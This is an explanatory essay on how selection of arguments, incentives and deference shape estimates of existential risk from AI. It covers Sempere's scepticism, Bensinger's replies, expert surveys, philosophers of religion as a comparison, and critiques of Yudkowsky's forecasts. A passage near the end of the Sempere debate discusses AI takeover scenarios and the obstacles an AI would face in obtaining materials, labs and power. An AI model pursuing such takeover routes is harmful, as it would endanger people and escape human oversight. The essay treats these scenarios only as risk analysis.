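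The estimate is also sensitive to progress in AI. A reader who otherwise agrees with Sempere but is now 90% confident that these systems will be feasible by 2070 would put the probability of doom at 22.5%.

Sempere did not think the gap between his figures and higher ones mattered much in practice, though it made him somewhat more concerned about unknown dangers and risks other than AI, and more favourable to measures that protect against many disasters at once, such as bunkers. He preferred the general aim of getting humanity safely through the century to an overriding focus on AI. In line with that preference, he later founded Sentinel, a non-profit that Alethios, in *Nuño Sempere*, describes as an early-warning system for large-scale catastrophes such as pandemics, wars and financial turmoil.

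Sempere worried more that if he discounted arguments because of the community that produced them, he might no longer be able to learn from good ones. He listed some ways around this, including testing which views best predict AI progress, experimenting with the latest models himself, and deferring to people he trusted for independent reasons. In *Skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, he also sought outside criticism by inviting readers of The Motte, a discussion forum, to tell him that he was "the crazy one".

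Sempere does not appear to have published a new personal P(doom) since. In November 2025 he wrote that some people want particular AI threat models to be right and "kind of bend evidence to fit their notions", so he was evidently still concerned about motivated reasoning.

Sempere's group, Samotsvety (2024), later gave a 10% chance that AI would directly kill more than a million people in a single year within the next ten years. This is a far smaller disaster than human extinction, with a much earlier deadline, so the figure is not an update to the earlier extinction estimate. It combines six forecasts that ranged from 1% to 40%, and one forecaster admitted to wavering between 0.2% and 20%.

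## The replies to Sempere on the Effective Altruism Forum

Sempere's essay also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the longest reply came from Rob Bensinger, who worked in communications at MIRI. He defended a worldview close to the one Sempere had absorbed and now doubted. Bensinger posts his own views, though he says he and MIRI "agree about an awful lot".

Bensinger granted part of Sempere's complaint. He found Soares's objection to splitting AI risk into steps persuasive but not ironclad, and he said people still have to look at the details to see how many things must go wrong. He thought Sempere was right to resist if Sempere's friends were claiming otherwise. He also thought the CFAR cofounder's account of early workshops was sadly realistic, although neither of the two workshops he had attended, in 2013 and 2018, had seemed dishonest to him.

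Sempere thought the selection of arguments mattered a great deal, while Bensinger thought it was a minor factor.

### The tenth argument and the thousandth

Bensinger's main reason was that the debate is old. He wrote that even if people put ten times as much effort into finding reasons to worry as into finding reasons to relax, the imbalance would matter much less by the thousandth argument than by the tenth, because few arguments would be left to find. Readers can also judge the existing arguments themselves.

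A simple model shows when this works. Suppose there are 100 arguments for doom and 100 against it waiting to be found, and each search turns up one at random, which somebody may already have found. The worried side always makes ten times as many searches:

| Searches for doom | Searches against | Arguments found for doom | Arguments found against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 100 | 10 | 63 | 10 |
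| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 63 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |

The effort is equally lopsided in every row, but the visible balance shifts from ten-to-one to even. Bensinger is therefore right that a tenfold imbalance can stop mattering. It stops mattering once the sceptics have searched thoroughly, however much more the other side has searched.

He suspected that people had put more total effort into arguing against AI danger than for it, but that the effort was shallower, like that put into winning an office argument or writing a newspaper editorial. People who search this way tend to find the same easy objections. If 20 of the 100 arguments against doom are easy and the sceptics look only among those, they will have the same 20 after a million searches as after a thousand.

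The arguments also change with the technology. Bensinger thought deep learning, the method behind modern AI, had raised the risk because it produces systems that developers can't easily understand or control. Sempere replied that a system trained by reinforcing past behaviour seemed safer than one pursuing a goal that programmers had written into it. Both arguments concern a kind of AI that had begun to succeed only in the decade or so before they wrote, so the earlier decades of debate could not have tested them.

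### Who gets paid to argue

In response to the claim about a long two-sided debate, Sempere wrote that Bensinger's job title was "Research Communications", but that no "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute" was paying anyone to say that MIRI was wrong.

Bensinger replied with a long list he had written in 2018 of reasons to worry less about AI. He thought Sempere's theory would have predicted that no such list existed. Another commenter, Sphor, liked the list but noted that it was a single post, and that Bensinger and MIRI had written much more emphasising the danger.

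The list is decent evidence that Bensinger is candid, which Sempere hadn't questioned. A candid person who expects catastrophe still has little reason to spend years building the best case that it won't happen. Bensinger said he had listed the reasons that moved him most, which may not be the ones a committed sceptic would develop.

Other comments gave Bensinger better evidence. One reader recommended the researcher Quintin Pope, who had thought about AI safety at length and put the probability of doom at about 5%, without specifying a date. Pope's work had lowered that reader's estimate considerably, and another reader said related ideas had lowered theirs. These counterarguments appeared without anyone having to fund a sceptical institute, and some people in the community were listening to them. But two readers changing their minds cannot show how many arguments are still missing.

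### The filtered-evidence trap

Bensinger took Sempere to be saying that people with high estimates either flinch from arguments against doom or deliberately hold them back. He warned that a reader who suspects this could end up dismissing high estimates no matter what the people giving them do. The reader will assume that someone who offers mostly arguments for doom is hiding the reasons for hope, and that someone who offers as many arguments for hope as for doom can't really think doom is likely.

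Sempere rejected the paraphrase. He replied that no conspiracy is needed to explain why there are so many medieval proofs of God, and that the stock of arguments about AI could be skewed in the same way without anyone being dishonest. He still thought he couldn't ignore that someone had filtered his evidence. Experiments, mathematical proofs and very compelling arguments would change his mind, but weak or fuzzy arguments would change it much less. He accepted that people who gave high estimates were sincere, but he didn't feel obliged to defer to them.

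A short calculation can show how a fair discount differs from the trap. Suppose a reader puts the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 10% and is about to read a report that may be one-sided or balanced. Worried people write most such reports, so the reader thinks there is a 90% chance of a one-sided report if extinction is coming and an 80% chance if it isn't. A one-sided report then raises the estimate to about 11%, while a balanced one lowers it to about 5%. Weighted by how likely each report is, the two estimates average 10%.

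The average has to equal the starting estimate, because a reader who expected the report to lower their estimate should have lowered it already. Someone who would lower their estimate after either report is therefore making the mistake that Bensinger feared.

A reader can follow Sempere's rule without making that error. He gives one-sided arguments less weight but doesn't count them as evidence against doom, and he didn't say that a balanced list would show its author to be insincere. But much of the case for doom in 2023 consisted of the fuzzy arguments he discounts most, so a reader who followed him strictly might respond too slowly if those arguments were right.

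Bensinger agreed with most of this and objected only to treating the volume of MIRI's warnings as a reason to discount them. He wrote that what matters is "some background model of the arguers", or of whatever shaped their views, because anyone who counts arguments ends up blaming people whether they argue a lot or a little.

A fair discount would therefore depend on what the arguers would have published if the danger had turned out to be small. If they would have published the same warnings anyway, a reader learns nothing from the warnings' existence, even if each is accurate. If they would have announced the good news or moved to another subject, a reader should give their warnings real weight. The discount should also shrink as capable people search harder for counterarguments, and as the arguments become easier to check, since a reader who can verify a proof doesn't need to know who paid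 for it. One example in the comments was Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism. Its supporters are as convinced as any ideologues, but experiments have confirmed the theory so thoroughly that their social ties are irrelevant.

The rule shouldn't count the number of warnings or the size of the estimate as separate factors. A reader who discounts all estimates of 80% because they are 80% has already decided that nobody can have good evidence for them. Bensinger accused Sempere of coming close to this. Sempere had called such estimates "probably just incorrect", which Bensinger read as a claim that almost nobody could have the evidence needed for such a view. That reading is harsher than the word "probably" justifies, but there is a real disagreement behind it. Bensinger believed he had evidence that others lacked, and he didn't think everyone else should share his level of alarm.

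### MIRI's history and a map of incentives

MIRI started out wanting to build human-level AI as quickly as possible, which gave Bensinger some evidence about what it would have said if it had found less danger. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, assumed that such AI would turn out well by default, but within a few years he examined that assumption more closely and concluded the opposite. The investor Peter Thiel, MIRI's first big donor, had taken its staff for technological optimists and stopped giving when he decided they were too gloomy. Bensinger didn't think MIRI had more money in 2023 than it would have had as an optimistic organisation.

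This history makes it unlikely that money caused the original change of mind. It is less informative about later recruits, who joined an organisation already known for its warnings. People who disagreed with them presumably applied elsewhere, so selection could have shaped MIRI's staff even if its founder followed the evidence. Bensinger acknowledged that people can be wrong for reasons other than pay.

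He also pointed out that a large stock of arguments for danger does not by itself reveal a bias, because the same stock would exist if the arguments were correct and people had spread them for that reason. To judge whether anything else was tilting the debate, he went through the short-term incentives of the groups involved. The table summarises his guesses:

| Group | Incentive | Likely effect on stated risk |
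|---|---|---|
| Academics in general | Sound respectable; avoid a subject that top journals rarely accept | Mostly silence |
| Journalists | Write sensational stories, more often bad news than good; stay close to respectable academic opinion | Mixed |
| The technology enthusiasts among whom MIRI began | Favour faster progress and oppose regulation, though less than 20 years earlier | Lower |
| Effective altruists around 2010 | Avoid sounding like cranks; focus on malaria and factory farming | Lower |
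| Effective altruists around 2023 | Share the worry of leaders and major funders without sounding extreme | Towards medium-sized estimates |
| Machine learning researchers | Deny that their own work is dangerous, admit only minor risks, or say nothing | Lower |

Bensinger thought the incentives of machine learning researchers mattered most. These researchers far outnumber people working on extinction risk, and they are the experts most outsiders would naturally defer to. He guessed that, outside journalism, people probably produced slightly more arguments against AI risk than for it.

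But if machine learning researchers prefer to say nothing, they are not supplying the careful counterarguments that Sempere found missing. Their silence may well make the public less worried, since people hear fewer warnings from experts, but it does not improve the sceptical case that newcomers to AI safety encounter. The public can therefore underestimate the danger for social reasons while the AI safety community overestimates it for different ones.

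Bensinger also concedes part of Sempere's complaint, because he says that effective altruists in 2023 could gain money and status by looking worried. But he says the rewards were for moderate worry, so they would pull a private estimate of 80% down and one of 0.1% up. Such incentives would explain a suspicious agreement around 5% or 10% better than they would explain the 96% that Sempere heard at a party. Bensinger also notes that incentives varied between groups of friends, and that in some groups people would think you were stupid for saying anything below 90%.

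He also argued that social pressure about AI was weaker inside the community than the opposite pressure outside it. The idea of machines killing everyone had always sounded weird to him, and having friends he could discuss it with seriously had made it easier to weigh. A commenter in the thread suggested that the community's distortions might be concentrated on AI, and that its members might have learned to resist ordinary social pressure but not the pressure they created themselves.

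Another commenter thought academics gain status and money from alarming findings that call for further research. The commenter's example was the ethics of self-driving cars, which they said had supported a small industry of concerned philosophers while hardly mattering in practice. If the commenter is right, academia may reward mild alarm about AI more than Bensinger supposed. Neither of them had measurements, and either account could explain most outcomes after the fact.

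### Commenters who supported Sempere

The same commenter reported an error in how effective altruists reason about AI, involving the orthogonality thesis. This thesis, associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, holds that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal. It counters the idea that a sufficiently intelligent machine must become kind, but it doesn't establish how likely a particular machine is to be hostile. Similarly, you can't work out where a driver is going just from knowing that the car can travel in any direction.

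The commenter had asked people what they took the thesis to mean, and guessed that between 20% and 80% of effective altruists thought it showed that dangerous goals were extremely likely. The commenter's examples included an adviser at 80,000 Hours and a published paper that called the goals of an advanced AI "essentially arbitrary" and cited Bostrom's work on the thesis. The commenter also cited a sentence from a book by the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, which said that such a system's aims would almost certainly differ from humanity's. But that sentence summarises a scenario from Bostrom's book and could rest on other arguments.

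A range of 20% to 80% is only a rough guess. Still, the error would matter if it were common, because everyone who made it would be wrong in the same direction and their agreement would look like confirmation. Sceptics also misread the thesis. Another comment in the thread complained that an article by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell had presented it as a claim about machines that have no goals until humans insert them. Much of the worry is that nobody knows how to insert a goal reliably.

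The commenter had also reviewed a draft article for 80,000 Hours, which said that "many experts now think" current methods could plausibly lead to AI that transforms the world. The commenter thought this was probably true but wanted evidence for the word "now", which implied that more experts had come to think so. Someone at Anthropic asked to keep the wording, and the sentence stayed in without a source. The article's author later explained that the claim was weak and based on conversations with many people in the field, and admitted worrying about selection bias in those conversations. The case is small, but thousands of readers may have taken the sentence as independent support for what AI safety researchers were already telling them.

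Bruce, another commenter, noticed that people who work on AI safety very often have ties to effective altruism or LessWrong, while many people outside those communities give much lower estimates. He compared this to a hypothetical case where doctors who are effective altruists tend to believe a disease is made up, but most of the medical profession thinks it is real. The effective altruists might have seen something others missed, but their disagreement with the profession would make him less confident that they were right.

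The comparison is useful but imperfect. Many people enter AI safety because they already fear AI, whereas people don't join effective altruism to doubt a disease. Membership would therefore be linked to worry about AI even if the community had no influence on anyone's judgement. Doctors also see the results of their treatments, while machine learning engineers have never observed an AI causing human extinction. The engineers' expertise bears more directly on how AI systems work than on whether society will keep control of them.

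Bruce was also worried about recruitment. A leader of 80,000 Hours had suggested that publicising unusual ideas helps attract open-minded and curious people. Bruce pointed out that it may equally attract people who are easily influenced, especially since many readers are students. In Trammell's terms, attracting such people would make the errors of those who remain more correlated.

Some commenters thought the moderate estimates were inflated too. An 80,000 Hours employee put existential risk from AI this century near 5%, a figure that partly reflected the discounted views of more worried experts. Another commenter replied that 5% looked like a stand-in for "can't rule it out". Given so much uncertainty, this commenter would expect honest estimates to differ by orders of magnitude, yet hardly anyone says 0.1% or 0.001%. The odds at 5% are about 53 times the odds at 0.1%, a larger gap than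 the 36-fold one between Sempere and the people he criticised. If the commenter is right, the moderate figures could be as badly distorted as the extreme ones. But people may also avoid 0.1% because they have considered it and think it is too low, and the clustering alone is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

Another commenter gave the kind of counterargument that Sempere thought was underdeveloped. Stories about AI takeover often involve engineered diseases or tiny machines, but rarely include much detail about how the AI would obtain materials and a laboratory, check that its designs work, or protect its electricity supply. Believers argue that an AI would have many possible plans. The commenter replied that the same few obstacles might block most of those plans, in which case having many plans wouldn't help the AI much. The commenter admitted not having read widely on the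 subject, so believers may have already answered the objection.

### Selection that lowers estimates

Some filters remove arguments for danger. In a separate Forum post, one author observed that the strongest argument for doom might be a demonstration that building a lethal AI is easier than people think. Anyone with such a demonstration would have good reason to keep it private, because publishing it could help someone build the AI. Readers who rely on public arguments would therefore underestimate the risk.

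If a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that somebody has found an easy route to lethal AI, and a 90% chance that anyone who found one would keep quiet, hearing nothing should lower the 20% only to about 18%. The silence is therefore weak evidence that nobody has found one. Withheld demonstrations resemble the counterarguments that sceptics never wrote, in that a reader has reason to suspect that both exist but cannot count them. Knowing that some arguments are missing on each side is a reason to be less confident in the public balance of arguments, but it doesn't show which way to correct it.

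People may also publish lower figures than they believe. Bensinger made this complaint in 2021, in comments on Carlsmith's report. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, a leading funder of AI safety work, wrote that there was "at least" a 10% chance of AI transforming the world within 20 years. His estimate was about timing, not doom, but it shows how giving only the bottom of a range leaves readers with the lowest number. In 2017, 80,000 Hours put the risk of a severe catastrophe from AI within 100 years at between 1% and 10%. Bensinger estimated that year that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the chance of a permanent and drastic loss of the future's value above 10%. If he was right, most of those researchers' estimates were higher than the published range.

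Another researcher doubted the 80% figure and offered to bet against it, and the disagreement led to a survey. According to one commenter's summary, safety researchers gave about 30%, somewhat less than Bensinger had expected, while the public estimates from Carlsmith, Karnofsky, 80,000 Hours and a 2008 survey were around 3%. The odds at 30% are about 14 times those at 3%. Part of the gap arises because the estimates answer different questions. Carlsmith's, for example, only covers the period up to 2070.

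The commenter thought biases on both sides could explain the rest. Organisations protect their reputations by publishing low figures, and safety work attracts people with severe concerns. The true value could then lie between 3% and 30%, but it need not, because one bias may be far larger than the other. Carlsmith replied that he had tried to avoid both errors, since exaggerating for the sake of caution has its own drawbacks.

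Even the correction for researchers' career choices is uncertain. If some people are more worried than others because of random error, those who enter the field will tend to overestimate the danger. But as one participant in the 2021 discussion pointed out, early entrants will be more accurate than everyone else if they are quicker to notice real warning signs.

Optimists can select their evidence too. In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen and the AI researcher Yann LeCun defended AI by recalling unfounded fears about earlier technologies, including fire, writing, the printing press, trains and computers. A critic on the Forum accused them of survivorship bias, which means judging a whole group by only the members that passed a filter no one noticed. Their examples were all technologies that turned out well. A complete list would also include technologies that people were right to warn about,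 such as airships, certain pesticides and food additives that cause cancer.

The optimists could repair the argument by counting every technology that attracted serious warnings and showing that most of the warnings were wrong. That count would be a reasonable starting point for many risks from AI, such as job losses or misinformation, but much weaker evidence about human extinction, because no one would have survived to record that a warning was correct.

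## The reply that those who stayed are those who examined the arguments

Selection doesn't always make a group's opinion less reliable. People who think bacteria are harmless rarely become specialists in infectious disease, but the specialists' agreement that bacteria cause disease is still good evidence, because they have studied the question far more closely than anyone else.

Defenders of high estimates of AI risk can say the same about AI safety researchers. These researchers chose to join the field, but many read for months first. They know the usual objections and the answers to them, and some began as doubters. People who left early never heard the later arguments, which may have answered the objection that made them leave. In Trammell's model of who keeps listening, whether a listener accepts an argument depends on luck. Defenders can reply that it also depends on skill at judging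 arguments, and that skilled listeners are more likely to stay if the case is good.

### Careful and careless hearers

Suppose 500 careful people and 500 careless people hear three rounds of arguments that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and each person leaves as soon as a round fails to convince them. A round convinces 70% of the careful people if the case is sound and 30% if it is flawed. It convinces a random half of the careless people in either case.

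If the case is sound, about 234 people stay and 73% of them are careful. If it is flawed, about 76 stay and only 18% are careful. Everyone who stays is a believer either way, so their agreement is still no evidence that the case is sound, but how many of them are careful is evidence. An observer who picked one at random and found that she was careful could multiply the odds that the case is sound by about four.

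That calculation depends on knowing that half of the original audience was careful. A community that recruits at leading universities might start with an audience that is 90% careful:

| Case | Careful people at the start | Number who stay | Careful share of those who stay | Careful share of those who leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 50% | 234 | 73% | 43% |
| Flawed | 50% | 76 | 18% | 53% |
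| Flawed | 90% | 37 | 66% | 91% |

Someone who met only the people who stayed would struggle to tell the first row from the last. Those who stay are more careful than those who leave if the case is sound, and less careful if it is flawed. Defenders of AI safety researchers therefore have to show that the researchers are cleverer and better read than the people who heard the same arguments and left, not only that they are clever and well read.

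Carefulness also has to help people reach the right answer. Suppose careful people like abstract arguments, so that each round convinces 60% of them whether or not the case is sound. About 63% of those who stay will then be careful in either situation, compared with 47% of those who leave, so the difference is not evidence that the case is sound. This is a real possibility in a subject where nobody has yet been able to check the answer.

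### Critics who engage badly

Raemon, the LessWrong user who grew more worried after reading bad criticism, was in effect offering evidence about the people who left. Raemon also complained that Noosphere89's 2025 post was about whom to defer to and ignored what the critics had written.

Raemon added that some recent critics had dealt with most of the real points. None had persuaded Raemon that AI was not extremely risky, although a few had suggested other ways of looking at the problem that might change what people should do.

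Noosphere89 at first counted bad criticism as weak evidence for the case, but called it "basically not an update at all" in a follow-up post, *The main way I've seen people turn ideologically crazy*. The post reproduces an essay by Andy Masley, who had watched several friends become trapped in extreme beliefs. In Masley's account, a person adopts an unusual idea, finds that nearly everyone who disagrees is misinformed or hostile, and becomes more confident in the idea as a result. Masley objects only to the increase in confidence, because most people know little about most subjects and will criticise any unusual idea badly, whether or not it is true.

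Masley, a vegan, often hears the objection that plants have feelings too. Vegans who hear enough objections like this can come to believe that there are no good ones, although committed animal welfare activists have made some.

How strongly bad objections support the case for AI doom depends on which critics a believer has read. Suppose a randomly chosen critic makes a bad objection 99% of the time if the case is sound, and 95% of the time if it is flawed. One bad objection then multiplies the odds that the case is sound by only 1.04. Twenty would multiply the odds by 2.3 if the critics' errors were independent, but they are much weaker evidence if the critics took their objections from the same few articles.

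A believer might instead seek out the best living critics. If this search has a 60% chance of finding a convincing objection when the case is flawed and a 10% chance when it is sound, finding none multiplies the odds that the case is sound by 2.25. About twenty independent chance conversations would be needed to shift the odds that much.

Raemon's remark about the better critics is therefore the more valuable of the two. Its weakness is that Raemon, who already believed in the danger, also judged whether the objections succeeded. Masley advises people to listen only to critics who know the basic facts and aren't simply fighting for their side. A commenter suggested anyone with a controversial opinion should be able to name their best critic, ideally someone they would want others to hear at length. Another commenter liked the idea but suspected people would learn to fake it.

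Noosphere89 thinks that people worried about AI made Masley's mistake around 2007 and 2008. The orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence had refuted two bad arguments for optimism: that a smarter machine would necessarily be good, and that a machine would not harm people unless it hated them or someone had programmed it to kill. In Noosphere89's account, people then became more confident of doom, even though somebody would have made those bad arguments whether or not AI was dangerous. Noosphere89 suspects that MIRI's views developed this way, and warns optimists against the same error when they refute weak arguments for doom.

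The reply is only partly right. Someone who gave a low estimate because she expected intelligent machines to be kind should have raised it when that argument failed, but someone who had never relied on the argument had no reason to change her estimate. Noosphere89 gives no evidence about which kind of person was more common.

Another commenter argued that if your critics reason terribly, you are unlikely to reason much better, so perhaps everyone's arguments are poor and nobody knows who is right.

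### What AI experts know about the case

The reply assumes that sceptics know the arguments less well than believers do. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that the least concerned were the least familiar with AI safety ideas. Respondents rated their knowledge of four concepts from AI safety and four from machine learning, and said how much they agreed with nine statements about AI.

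A third of them had never heard of the alignment problem, or had heard of it and knew nothing more. The alignment problem is the difficulty of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, and it is about as basic as the subject gets. For instrumental convergence the figure was 63%. (Field's summary puts the share who had heard of instrumental convergence at only 21%, but this conflicts with the detailed results, in which 37% knew at least a little about it.)

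These results fit the reply, but they would look much the same if the case for doom were flawed. People who find the first arguments weak have little reason to learn the vocabulary of the later ones, just as atheists tend to know less theology than priests. And many of Field's respondents had probably never heard the case, so they can't be counted among the people who left, whether careful or careless.

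Field also found that safety researchers knew slightly less about machine learning, especially the harder topics. If general technical knowledge indicates how carefully someone considered the arguments, the people who stayed do slightly worse. Neither measure tests how well someone judges an argument.

The sample is also small. Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10% responded. Most of the safety researchers came from Field's own fellowship programme in Cambridge. Their average scores are all consistent with a group of seven, so probably only seven of them rated the statements.

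On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), these safety researchers averaged 1.6 for the claim that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. Academics averaged 3.3 and people in industry 3.6. The gap is wide, but it is weak evidence about the whole field because there were only seven safety researchers, from much the same place.

The safety researchers were also more inclined to believe that existing methods could produce AI that does science better than the best human scientists. They averaged 3.6, while the other two groups averaged about 2.3 or 2.4. Progress since the survey favours the safety researchers' view, and this is one of the few statements that events could have begun to settle. This supports the reply, though the statement concerns what AI will be able to do more than whether people will keep control of it.

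### Philosophers of religion

Philosophy of religion offers better data on the same dispute. The Samotsvety discussion compared people worried about AI with Christian apologists, but nobody there had figures. Philosophers have surveyed their profession several times, and philosophers of religion disagree sharply with other philosophers.

In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, a large poll of academic philosophers, about 67% of respondents accepted or leaned towards atheism and 19% towards theism. Among specialists in philosophy of religion, 69.5% favoured theism. The odds that a specialist is a theist are therefore about ten times the odds for philosophers as a whole.

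*Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?*, an online essay by a convert to theism, uses these figures to argue that the specialists are the relevant experts because they have examined the arguments for God closely, while a leading philosopher of language may never have studied them in any depth. The essay accepts that believers are more likely to choose the specialism, but argues that selection has shaped the wider profession too, because religious students may avoid a subject that seems hostile to them.

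That is a fair warning about the comparison group, but it doesn't show that the reply is right. If selection can produce an atheist majority among philosophers, it can also produce a theist majority among the specialists, and then neither majority is much evidence about God.

To separate the effect of selection from the effect of study, we need to know what specialists believed before they studied the subject. In *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, De Cruz (2018) asked philosophers of religion open questions and analysed 139 sets of answers. About 61% of respondents were theists, nearly all of them Christians. In the earlier surveys De Cruz lists, 60% to 73% of philosophers of religion were theists, compared with 12% to 24% of other philosophers.

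44% of respondents mentioned their religious upbringing, identity or experience when asked why they had specialised. Only 7% said they wanted to defend or spread their views, so the field's reputation for apologetics is at least exaggerated.

De Cruz also asked how their beliefs had changed. The answers make it possible to reconstruct the earlier views of the 118 respondents who were theists, atheists or agnostics at the time of the survey, if everyone who reported no conversion is assumed to have been on the same side throughout:

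| Earlier view | Theist now | Atheist or agnostic now |
|---|---|---|
| Religious believer | 74 | 12 |
| Atheist or agnostic | 11 | 21 |

On this reconstruction, 86 of the 118 had been believers and 85 were theists when they answered. Conversions to and from theism almost cancelled out, so nearly all of the theist majority was there from the start.

It is harder to say how studying the arguments changes a person's beliefs, because De Cruz's figures on 23 converts can be read either way. Former believers made up 12 of the 33 atheists and agnostics, while former nonbelievers made up only 11 of the 85 theists, which suggests that study favours atheism. But 14% of those who started as believers lost their faith, while 34% of those who started as nonbelievers became theists, which suggests the opposite.

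Both comparisons are imperfect because the survey reached only people in the field. A nonbeliever who comes to believe in God has a new reason to take up philosophy of religion, which would inflate the 34%. A believer who loses her faith may lose interest in the subject and leave, which would make the 14% too low. Some conversions also happened during undergraduate study, before the person had specialised.

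Experiments that De Cruz cites give another reason for doubt. Theist philosophers rated arguments for God's existence more highly than atheists did, and atheists rated arguments against it more highly. Their philosophical training had evidently not removed the influence of their prior beliefs. In terms of the example above, these are careful hearers whose rate of accepting an argument depends on what they already believe, which makes their care much less useful.

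De Cruz concludes that prejudice is a smaller problem than critics suppose, because only 18% of the respondents reported little or no change in their religious views, and many had become less dogmatic or had found better grounds for what they believed. But a skilled apologist also finds better grounds for old beliefs, so these responses show that the specialists kept thinking but not that their thinking led them towards the truth.

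De Cruz does not think self-selection alone should make a philosopher change her mind. A Christian who learns that his upbringing drew him to philosophy of religion has not learned that his conclusions are wrong. De Cruz worries more about positions that nobody in the field has examined. Most specialists weigh Christian theism against scientific naturalism and ignore polytheism, Jainism and much else, largely because of where they grew up. This is similar to the selection of arguments. AI safety researchers could know every published argument and still overlook positions that nobody in their field has examined.

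### Beliefs before and after joining AI safety

The analogy with religion is imperfect, and the differences help both sides. Many philosophers of religion absorbed their faith as children, before they could assess an argument, whereas hardly anyone grows up believing that AI will cause human extinction. People in and around effective altruism typically first encountered its ideas at about the age of 20, through a friend, a website or a book. Those who were already worried when they joined AI safety had therefore probably been persuaded by something they heard or read. That favours the reply, although being persuaded by a friend does not show that the argument was good.

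Dissent is easier to see in philosophy of religion than in AI safety. Thirty-three of De Cruz's respondents worked in the field as atheists or agnostics. The subject remains interesting to people who think God does not exist, whereas an AI safety researcher who decides that the danger is negligible loses the main reason for doing the job. If most such researchers leave, agreement among those who remain is weaker evidence than the same agreement among philosophers. Philosophers face pressure too, since 30% of De Cruz's respondents worked at faith-based institutions, though some of these institutions were religious in little more than name.

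AI safety seems to have no equivalent of De Cruz's survey. There are individual stories of people changing their minds in both directions. Holden Karnofsky, the funder, criticised the case for worrying about AI before he came to share much of the concern, and Quintin Pope's work made at least one reader less worried.

A count of such stories would mostly measure who likes to write about changing their mind. Someone who concludes that AI is safe and takes a job in another field has no particular reason to tell anyone, and her former colleagues may assume she left for the money.

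Better evidence would not be hard to collect. The organisers of an introductory course on AI safety could ask newcomers, before the first reading, for their independent impressions of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100. They could then follow everyone for several years, including those who drop out.

Suppose 200 people start the course with an average estimate of 8%, and the 60 who later work in the field average 20%. If those 60 already averaged 18% at the start, selection accounts for most of the difference between them and the rest. If they started at 8% like everyone else, their estimates rose after they arrived, possibly because of the arguments or the people around them.

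People who finished the reading but left for unrelated reasons, such as a partner's job in another city, would help distinguish those two explanations. If their estimates had also risen to about 20%, pressure from colleagues is unlikely to be the cause. The closest group so far is the sceptical forecasters who spent weeks studying the case but never joined the field.

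## Deference to Yudkowsky and the problem of shared sources

In spring 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, was telling the public that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. In a LessWrong post, he proposed that people could now hope only to "die with dignity". The post contained few arguments but caused a great stir.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who is less worried about AI than many of his colleagues, thought the reaction showed how much people trusted Yudkowsky personally. In *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (2022), he argued that people estimating the risk should not defer to Yudkowsky more than to any other clever person who has thought about it for a long time. He considered deference itself sensible for beginners, and noted that Yudkowsky doesn't ask for it.

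Garfinkel put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI in the low to middle single digits this century. The odds at 99% are about 1,900 times the odds at 5%, so even slight deference to Yudkowsky has a large effect. Someone who starts at 5% and gives a quarter of the weight to a 99% estimate ends up at 28.5%.

### Yudkowsky's forecasting record

Garfinkel's case rests mainly on five examples. The table sets them beside the replies of commenters who defended Yudkowsky:

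| Date | Yudkowsky's view | Garfinkel's criticism | Defenders' reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Machines that build things atom by atom would arrive by 2010 and cause human extinction by default | They did not arrive | He was about 20, and has disowned what he wrote before 2002 |
| 2001 | His small team's AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | It did not | The text called this "only a guess" |
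| 2008 | A few programmers with little computing power could find a key insight, and their AI would then rapidly improve itself | Progress has taken huge amounts of computing power and data | An abrupt jump may still come |
| Early 2010s | The chance of doom was around 50% | The arguments had important gaps | The arguments were sound, and 50% may have been too low |
| 2016 | Theorems about rational choice reveal much about how advanced AI would behave | They reveal little or nothing | Critics misunderstood how he used them |

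Only the first two are clear failures. Yudkowsky still held the later views in 2022, so citing them as errors assumes that Garfinkel is right about AI. One commenter pointed out that Garfinkel could hardly blame Yudkowsky for not admitting mistakes he didn't think he had made.

The same commenter compared the 1999 prediction to a silly school essay and said anyone's teenage opinions would look as bad. Garfinkel disagreed. Few people of that age decide that a new technology will probably kill everyone within about a decade and then found an organisation to prevent it. The old prediction also closely resembles the current one, which makes it more relevant than an unrelated youthful error.

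Garfinkel described his examples as cherry-picked, and cherry-picking limits what they can prove. Suppose a reader thinks 30% of influential thinkers are badly overconfident, and a determined critic could find two dramatic mistakes in the writings of perhaps 90% of the overconfident ones and 60% of the others. Finding two such mistakes in one thinker's writings raises the probability that this thinker is badly overconfident from 30% to only about 39%. If the critic instead listed all of the thinker's main predictions and found nearly every one overconfident, which might happen with 90% of the overconfident thinkers and 10% of the others, the probability would rise to about 79%.

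Garfinkel had considered making that stronger kind of claim. In reflections he added after the discussion, he explained that he had the impression that a dramatic, overconfident belief guided Yudkowsky's work at every stage of his career, but realised he couldn't defend this without a thorough count, which he didn't want to spend the time on. He also conceded that the post did little to support its central claim, because it never weighed Yudkowsky's bad predictions against his long experience. He still thought the record suggested a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

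### Bold ideas and accurate probabilities

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, made a different objection. He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but regarded him as one of the few best thinkers in the world on a very difficult topic. For people who open up a new field, he wrote, "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He argued that more cautious researchers have cleaner records partly because they never made a big claim. Ngo also counted it in Yudkowsky's favour that effective altruists had moved strongly towards his views over the previous decade.

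Garfinkel replied that being innovative is different from being well calibrated. The first person to take a neglected theory seriously may have noticed something others missed, or may become confident too easily, and pioneers also grow attached to their theories. He thought the community had already accepted that AI risk was serious and now needed to know whether the probability was nearer 5% or 99%, and that originality was a poor guide to this.

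Ngo's point about the community's movement is also weaker than it looks, because he offered no way to tell whether effective altruists moved because they found Yudkowsky's arguments convincing or out of admiration for him. Their movement supports him in the first case but mostly reflects his influence in the second.

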